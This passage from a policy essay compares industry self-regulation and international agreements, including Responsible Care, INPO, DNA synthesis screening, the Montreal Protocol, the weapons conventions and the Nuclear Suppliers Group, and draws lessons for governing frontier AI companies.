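Their comparison may be biased because companies choose whether to join, and those that joined may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias by looking for reasons to join that had no direct effect on the plant under study. For a company with several plants, they used the circumstances of its other plants. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper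 for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at these plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that know-how gained in New Jersey doesn't spread to Louisiana. If it does, these figures probably make the programme look better than it was. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the earlier draft, with fewer plants, found increases of 7–9% in some analyses and no change in others. Neither version found that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

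#### How weak companies join for cover

A company with a poor record has the most to gain from an industry code that makes all its members look alike. Suppose customers, regulators and campaigners can't easily see how much each company pollutes. Without a common code, they can learn something from how each company responds to criticism. Once the companies all sign the same code, the dirty ones are harder to pick out. Membership also helps a company after an accident, because it can tell a court that it was following accepted practice. If the code requires no particular result and nobody checks compliance, this protection costs very little, and a company under less pressure can spend less on cleaning up.

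Economists call the first problem adverse selection (the wrong companies join) and the second moral hazard (companies take less care once they have protection). King and Lenox found that members polluted more than other companies of their size in the same line of business, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce. But members also tended to be large, well-known companies with reputations to protect, and King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting dirtier over time.

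#### Accidents and outside audits

The programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The programme probably worked better on accidents because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most pollution affects people outside the company. A code without penalties can spread useful knowledge among companies that already want to use it, but it gives them little reason to spend money on protecting others.

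When the press reported King and Lenox's results, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect of this change on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018). One plausible explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, and a plant can have excellent procedures while emitting as much as before. Outside audits of AI companies could have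 the same problem if they check only whether a company follows its own process.

### Nuclear operators: inspection by peers

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to police safety at their plants. INPO has no legal power, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

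About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits each plant to watch how it runs, and INPO then grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on the evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. He considered the chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

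*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation for why utilities accepted this. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so every operator had a stake in how safely the worst one ran its plants. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, for example, led Germany to close its nuclear plants.

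American law also gives operators a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on the plant, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The commentator Devanney argues that utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

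INPO is backed by the threat of action from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The peer pressure could also lead to people losing their jobs. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, and a scathing INPO report then helped to force out the utility's two top executives.

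#### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants run far better than they did in 1980. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, plants' output rose from 56% of the maximum possible to 88%. No American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since, though there have been close calls. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, a problem that both INPO and the NRC had missed.

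Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, some of the weaker plants closed, and in the 1990s competition in electricity markets began to reward reliable plants. All the utilities joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, a difficulty that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in other concentrated industries. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

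Safety also made financial sense for utilities. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so much of what INPO asked for paid for itself. In the 1980s, most utilities also had a local monopoly, and the state set their prices, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but no customers. Frontier AI companies, unlike American nuclear operators at that time, compete for the same customers.

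New nuclear companies now have less reason to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026, although several others said they might join later. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape because they haven't yet experienced its benefits. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because its chair considers the industry's own safety culture strong. If INPO worked because a strict regulator backed it, fewer inspections could weaken it just as less experienced companies enter the industry.

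### DNA screening: members and the companies that undercut them

Researchers can order synthetic DNA online. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London. His story showed that many suppliers didn't check what they were selling. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common precautions and, as Epstein and colleagues recount, to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

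The next attempt nearly became a race to the bottom. By 2009 a group of German companies had drafted a code under which a computer would check each order and a human expert would examine anything suspicious. Then two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper but would miss more. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the cheaper method was weaker than what many companies were already doing, and the two companies withdrew it within months. In November 2009 they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol that included expert review.

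Members of the consortium agreed to compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity, refuse suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The five founders said in their announcement, ATUM (formerly DNA2.0)'s *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that they had about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. It is less clear how strictly the consortium checks its members. One supplier advertises itself as a "screening-verified member" in GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis Services*, which suggests some kind of test. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), describes the existing system as largely a patchwork of companies vouching for themselves.

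#### What screening costs and what it misses

Screening requires experts, who are expensive, and the price of DNA has fallen so far that little margin is left to pay them. A supplier that skips screening can charge less or deliver faster. According to NTI, the preamble to the American government's new policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with rivals that don't screen.

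Most large nucleic acid suppliers kept screening orders anyway. A 2015 report cited by Epstein and colleagues found widespread voluntary compliance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones were inconsistent. More than 700 suppliers are now known worldwide, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it.

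Market share overstates the protection, because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier. Even careful suppliers can miss dangerous orders. In a test reported by MIT researchers in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, measures its 2030 goal by the number of companies instead of their capacity. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

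#### From promise to law

The American government first published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before the main requirements took effect. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

Under the new policy, federally funded life scientists must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. As in the arrangement that followed Asilomar, a public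 funder imposes the penalty, but here suppliers also have a commercial reason to comply, because without certification they lose every customer who depends on federal grants.

The policy still doesn't cover private buyers. They include the funders of about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). Experts quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover DNA-printing machines already in laboratories, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

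Two bills in Congress would go further. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and tests that imitate an attacker. The European Union is considering similar rules, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Such laws apply to foreign suppliers only when they sell in the countries that pass them, so closing the remaining gaps might take a treaty.

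In June 2026, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for a law requiring screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already pay for screening have a selfish reason to want such a law, since it would impose the same cost on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules can also favour big companies, which find it easier to comply. Still, a law that closes a dangerous gap may be worth having even if it also helps the companies that lobbied for it.

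### What separated success from failure

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first measured Responsible Care, lists three features of effective programmes: an outside threat, such as regulation; impartial checks on whether members comply; and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The four cases support the first most clearly. INPO had the backing of the NRC and the insurers, and the NIH could take away grants, while a chemical company that ignored its industry's code risked almost nothing. Impartial checks matter too, but the audits after 2005 suggest that they achieve little unless the auditor measures actual harm and a bad result has consequences. A forum can also do harm, as when German carmakers used technical meetings to collude over emissions technology.

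The cases suggest that success also depends on whether every company takes part and on who suffers when one is careless. INPO included every operator, so no utility could save money by staying out, while DNA makers that screen orders have spent years competing with suppliers that don't. Chemical companies reduced the accidents that hurt them but not the pollution that hurt their neighbours. The law made nuclear operators help pay for accidents at one another's plants, so each had a financial stake in the others' safety. If frontier AI companies similarly had to help pay for damage that any of them caused, they would have a reason to inspect one another, which they now mostly lack.

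Four cases can't prove a rule, especially when all four are well known and at least partly American. The conditions also tend to occur together, so we can't tell which of them made INPO work, or whether it would have worked among companies that competed as fiercely as AI companies do.

| | Asilomar | Responsible Care | INPO | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the promise specific? | Yes, it named the experiments | No, members chose their own pollution targets | Yes, with grades for each plant | Yes, for consortium members |
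| Who checked? | Nobody during the pause; later the NIH and local committees | Members themselves; outside auditors from 2005 | Peers from other utilities, backed by the NRC | Mostly the suppliers themselves; NIST under the new policy |
| What did breaking it cost? | Reputation at first, later grants | Almost nothing | Executives' standing, insurance and possible shutdown | Little so far; federally funded customers under the new policy |
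| Could outsiders undercut members? | Hardly, as there was no market yet | Yes | No, every nuclear utility joined | Yes |
| Did members keep it when it was expensive? | Barely tested | Not on pollution | Partly tested, since safety often paid | Most large suppliers did |
| What was the result? | The pause held, but the danger proved smaller than feared | Fewer accidents, but no extra cut in pollution | Much safer plants, for several possible reasons | Wide screening by large suppliers, with serious gaps |

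## When have governments agreed to restrain a profitable technology?

An industry that polices itself has little power over companies that don't join, especially foreign ones. Governments have more power because they control what crosses their borders, but they also face the free rider problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 overcame it and ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three other agreements, on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear exports, had more mixed results.

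### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are cheap, stable chemicals that don't catch fire or poison people. Companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on earth from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

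#### How DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and at first fought regulation. In 1975 it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it argued that the science was still too uncertain to act on (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). DuPont later said it had thought there was time to wait because the theory predicted only gradual damage.

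Consumers turned against CFCs before governments restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. The United States banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols in 1978. Most European governments didn't, so European producers kept their aerosol business while American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. American factories had spare capacity, and the price of CFCs, after inflation, didn't rise for more than a decade. The ban therefore gave American producers less reason to defend CFCs, and it showed DuPont what it could lose if the United States acted alone again.

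DuPont had also been looking for substitutes, and spent some $70 million on the search in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Its scientists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s, new studies lowered the estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped funding the work.

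In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By 1986 officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobby group concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's own scientists then found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit.

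DuPont had commercial reasons too. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. They were also hard to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. Customers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of their products. If a refrigerator costs $500 and contains $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at seven times the price adds only $12. But no customer would switch voluntarily, so the market for substitutes depended on governments ending the sale of CFCs.

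DuPont still wanted a slow transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still said the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company said it would phase out the most damaging CFCs completely. Those CFCs brought in $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, or about 2% of DuPont's sales.

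Accounts differ on how helpful DuPont was. Smith (1998) describes a company that lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for a binding treaty and then for a stronger one. Greenpeace's case study, *Du Pont*, describes one that campaigned against effective controls even after the treaty was signed. Both can be largely right, because from 1986 DuPont wanted a limit that bound its foreign rivals, but until March 1988 it resisted a rapid one. DuPont kept its 1975 promise in 1988, when it had a more profitable product to sell.

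#### Why almost every country joined

The treaty could still have failed if production had moved to countries that stayed out. To prevent this, its trade section, *Article 4* (published by the UN Environment Programme), required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A ban on imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, was to follow. Members also had to study whether they could ban products made with CFCs that did not contain them. A non-member that could show it was keeping to the treaty's limits was exempt.

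In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade limits made joining worthwhile, because a country outside the treaty would lose its suppliers and its export markets. The threat was believable because carrying it out would keep members' factories from losing business to countries with no limits. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough.

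The pressure to join grows as more countries join. Suppose a country trades the affected goods with ten others, trade with each is worth 1, and switching to substitutes would cost 4. If seven of the ten have joined, staying out costs the country 7 in lost trade. Joining also costs 7, with 3 in lost trade with the other countries and 4 for the switch. Once an eighth country joins, joining costs 6 and staying out costs 8. If somebody else pays for the switch, joining is already cheaper when six have joined.

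Rich countries helped pay for developing countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They had done little to cause ozone depletion, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that India was planning to expand its use of CFCs. India and China said they would join only if they got financial help. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million for India and China. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. By June 2026 the fund had allocated $4.5 billion to 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

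The threat of trade restrictions probably helped persuade South Korea to join the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The country was on its way to making all the CFCs it needed, and it expected the switch to other chemicals to cost far more than the treaty's fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly products that factories had cleaned with CFCs, and a possible ban on products made with CFCs threatened its access to American and European buyers. In 1993 the treaty's experts advised against that ban, the one that would have hurt South Korea most, because in many cases no test could show whether a manufacturer had used CFCs.

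#### What the treaty achieved

The members of the Montreal Protocol soon tightened its limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to the end of 1995. They could act quickly because a change to an existing timetable binds every member six months after they adopt it, without new ratification. They need a formal amendment only to add new substances.

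Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) fell by 88% in the European Union, by 85% in Japan, and to roughly zero in the United States. Over the same period, consumption nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. The treaty still allowed this, as developing countries had until 2010 to stop. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that a 2022 scientific assessment confirmed the phase-out of nearly 99% of the banned substances worldwide.

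Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. That is how they discovered in 2018 that somebody was again releasing CFC-11, one of the banned gases. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* puts the increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

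A legal exemption may do more damage than the cheating. The treaty doesn't limit the use of these substances as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators thought very little would escape and this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, compared with the 0.5% they had assumed. Down To Earth reports an estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

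The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurement, but NOAA (2026), the American government's atmospheric agency, blames unusual weather. It says the hole would have been larger if ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere had stayed at their peak level, and that the ozone layer should recover later this century.

#### How much depended on substitutes?

When governments signed the treaty, most uses of CFCs had no good replacement on the market. The industries that used them argued that no affordable alternatives existed and that their products would suffer. DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years if there were enough incentive. The treaty provided that incentive, and DuPont's spending on the search rose to more than $45 million in 1989. Rival producers pooled their tests of whether the new chemicals were toxic, while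 competing to sell them.

Many CFC users found cheaper alternatives of their own. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. The treaty was therefore possible before substitutes were ready, but it depended on the leading producers believing that they could make substitutes and profit from them. Without that belief, DuPont would have had much less reason to change sides. The United States might still have tightened its own rules, but that would have drawn the same complaint about foreign competitors as in 1978.

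Barrett accepts that the conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals cost little for the number of skin cancer deaths it prevented, and the companies that made them were best placed to make the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would have none of these advantages.

### Two weapons treaties and two industries

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons, and both affect industries that use the same materials for peaceful purposes. Inspectors visit chemical plants but not biological facilities.

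#### Chemical makers accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both ink and mustard gas. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects a selection of the declared plants. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, it inspected about 240 a year. A plant that handles chemicals on the second list gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors can stay for up to four days. The company may cover equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see, as long as it finds another way to show that it complies.

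The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body that had launched Responsible Care, helped shape these rules during the negotiations and then lobbied the United States Senate to approve the treaty. Its members were giving up almost nothing they wanted to sell, and staying out would have cost them more, because from 2000 treaty members could no longer trade chemicals on the second list with non-members. The association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. This was a lobby's estimate of the sales at risk, and the true loss might have been much smaller, but it gave senators a business reason to vote for inspections. Opponents replied that dangerous countries would stay out or cheat, and that inspectors might steal trade secrets. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

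By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The treaty has worked less well against governments that lie. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators found that its forces kept using chemical weapons. Routine inspections cover only the sites a country declares. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any other site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The US Congress also weakened the system in the United States by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

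#### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no means of checking compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer.

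From 1995 to 2001 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and allow visits to them. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and would do little to catch cheats.

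Drug companies did have secrets to lose, since a medicine's value can lie in a single strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and an inspector could carry away a strain on a swab. The American drug industry opposed routine visits. Chemical companies had raised similar worries and found ways to deal with them, but drug companies had less reason to try, because the draft included no trade penalty like the one that had won over the chemical companies.

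The American government also had secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the government had built a small germ factory from parts bought on the open market, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, to study the threat. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but declaring it would still have been awkward, and the same projects in another country would have looked like a weapons programme.

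The technical doubts were also serious. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas takes tonnes of ingredients, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from one small vial in ordinary equipment and clean up within days. United Nations inspectors in Iraq, who had far wider powers than the protocol would have given, needed four years to get the country to admit it had made biological weapons. They succeeded by tracing tonnes of imported bacterial nutrients that Iraq couldn't account for. Inspection can therefore work in biology, but it may need more access than most governments will grant.

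Trade secrets alone probably didn't defeat the protocol, given how the chemical industry had coped. The checks would also have put the American government's own biodefence secrets at risk, and the technical doubts made them seem hardly worth that risk. Those doubts would have mattered less to a government with little to hide, because weak checks can still be better than none. Other countries had objections too, but the American refusal meant they never had to say whether they would have signed.

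### Selling reactors without selling bombs

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The test embarrassed both suppliers just as rising oil prices were creating new customers for nuclear power.

Competition for reactor customers was increasing the danger that nuclear weapons would spread. A country that wanted to sell reactors could improve its offer by adding a plant to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used fuel, and either can bring the buyer close to a bomb. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both technologies along with up to eight reactors, a deal worth billions of dollars. American companies couldn't match the offer because their government wouldn't let them export such plants. Meanwhile, France was arranging to sell plutonium extraction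 plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

Countries that sold nuclear equipment faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each could win orders by offering extras that made all of them less safe. In 1975, seven suppliers, including France, West Germany and the Soviet Union, began to meet privately in London. The group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978. Members would sell nuclear equipment only to buyers who promised not to use it for explosives and who let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect it. They would also show "restraint" in selling enrichment and plutonium plants.

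The suppliers could agree because each gave up only an extra that helped it sell reactors, and knew that its rivals were giving it up too. The United States could also apply pressure, since it made much of the reactor fuel that other countries needed. France announced in 1976 that it would sell no more plutonium plants, and later dropped the sale to Pakistan. West Germany made a similar announcement in 1977 but kept its contract with Brazil.

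#### Where sales won

The guidelines required a buyer to accept inspections of what it bought, but it could still run other nuclear sites in secret. Canada and the United States came to insist on inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear sites, while West Germany and others did not. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German reactor, with a heavy-water plant from Switzerland, over a Canadian offer with stricter conditions. The group did not adopt the stricter rule until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. By then few countries were ordering reactors, so the rule cost the suppliers less than it would have in the 1970s.

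Members have since bent that rule too. Russia sold fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 2001 over the objections of nearly every other member. In 2008 the group exempted India altogether, although India had never opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. The United States led the campaign for the exemption. American business groups spoke of contracts worth up to $150 billion, but Washington also wanted India as a partner against China. Fifteen years later, American companies had still not sold India a reactor, partly because an Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents. China joined the group in 2004 and kept building reactors in Pakistan, justifying some of them by a deal it said it had made before joining.

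The guidelines aren't legally binding and carry no penalty. They rely on each government's export licences and on the IAEA's inspectors. A later addition addresses undercutting. When a member refuses to export certain items that have both civilian and nuclear uses, it tells the others, and they agree not to make a similar sale without consulting it first. This brings one supplier's refusal closer to a refusal by all of them, but only as long as no member wants the sale enough to go ahead anyway.

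### What makes an agreement hold

Barrett argues that a treaty must simultaneously get countries to join, get them to comply, and require a large change in what they do. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up the rest. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30% of it. But the country also had to consent to its next target, so it could bargain for an easy one or leave. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, and it suffered no consequences.

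| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did industry give up? | A whole product line | Almost no sales, but some privacy | Almost no sales | Enrichment and plutonium plants, and some buyers |
| What did it get? | A market for dearer substitutes, and limits on foreign rivals | Continued trade with members | Very little | Protection against being undercut |
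| Who checks? | Governments report; scientists measure the air | International inspectors | Nobody | National export officials; the IAEA inspects buyers |
| What does staying out or cheating cost? | Loss of trade and funding | Loss of some trade; other penalties are political | Little, unless other governments act | Other members' disapproval |
| Did it hold when it was expensive? | Mostly, though the expense was less than feared | Industry was barely tested; some governments cheated | No, the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Sometimes |

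Of these four cases, only the Montreal Protocol made companies stop selling a successful product, and those companies had a substitute to sell. The other three required much less of industry. Governments have therefore seldom, if ever, agreed to give up a large and growing source of income with nothing to replace it.

#### Does AI resemble any of these cases?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, as well as export controls, for lessons that apply to AI. These include strong verification, incentives to join, and a way to update the rules as the technology changes. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are a good example of updating rules quickly, but even they took years to agree, which may be too slow for AI.

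As with CFCs and reactors, few companies can produce AI at the frontier, and the supply of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that verifying an agreement on AI that needs thousands of specialised chips could be about as hard as verifying nuclear arms agreements, which governments have managed to do. But this would require preparation, including ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and Baker warns that verification will be harder if governments wait until they need it.

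Critics doubt that the chokepoint will last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. On this view, AI is closer to biology than to nuclear power, because a finished model can be copied as easily as a microbe can be grown. But building the next frontier model still takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, so an agreement might slow frontier development even if it couldn't stop older abilities from spreading.

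Trade limits would be harder to copy for AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries with adequate AI rules. Other countries could then refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The limit on goods has the same weakness as the plan to ban electronics cleaned with CFCs, since nobody can tell from a product whether an AI model helped to design it. Withholding chips is more practical because they are physical objects made by few companies, but those companies and their governments will be tempted to keep selling, as the reactor trade shows.

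AI also has military uses, which CFCs did not. A government that uses AI for defence will be as reluctant to let inspectors in as the American government was in 2001. AI also involves far more money. The fund that brought developing countries into the Montreal Protocol has allocated less in 35 years than Anthropic now earns in a month.

The greatest difference is how much the companies have to lose. DuPont gave up about 2% of its sales and expected to earn more from the replacement, while frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. General ability has no substitute, because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers pay for. Narrower rules have better prospects. If governments required strong protection against theft, or tests for dangerous abilities before release, companies that already do these things well would gain an advantage over those that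 don't, much as DuPont did, and might lobby for the rules. A limit on the pace of development would give them no new product, so its appeal would have to come from the assurance that their rivals were slowing down too.

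## Can a company's legal form keep profit second?

Before it makes large profits, a company can try to bind itself by choosing a legal form that limits what investors can demand. OpenAI began as a charity and has loosened its limits on profit as it needed more money. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, but it has given a trust with no financial stake the right to choose most of its directors.

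### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on good causes, but they must be able to explain how shareholders will eventually benefit. They have the least freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it.

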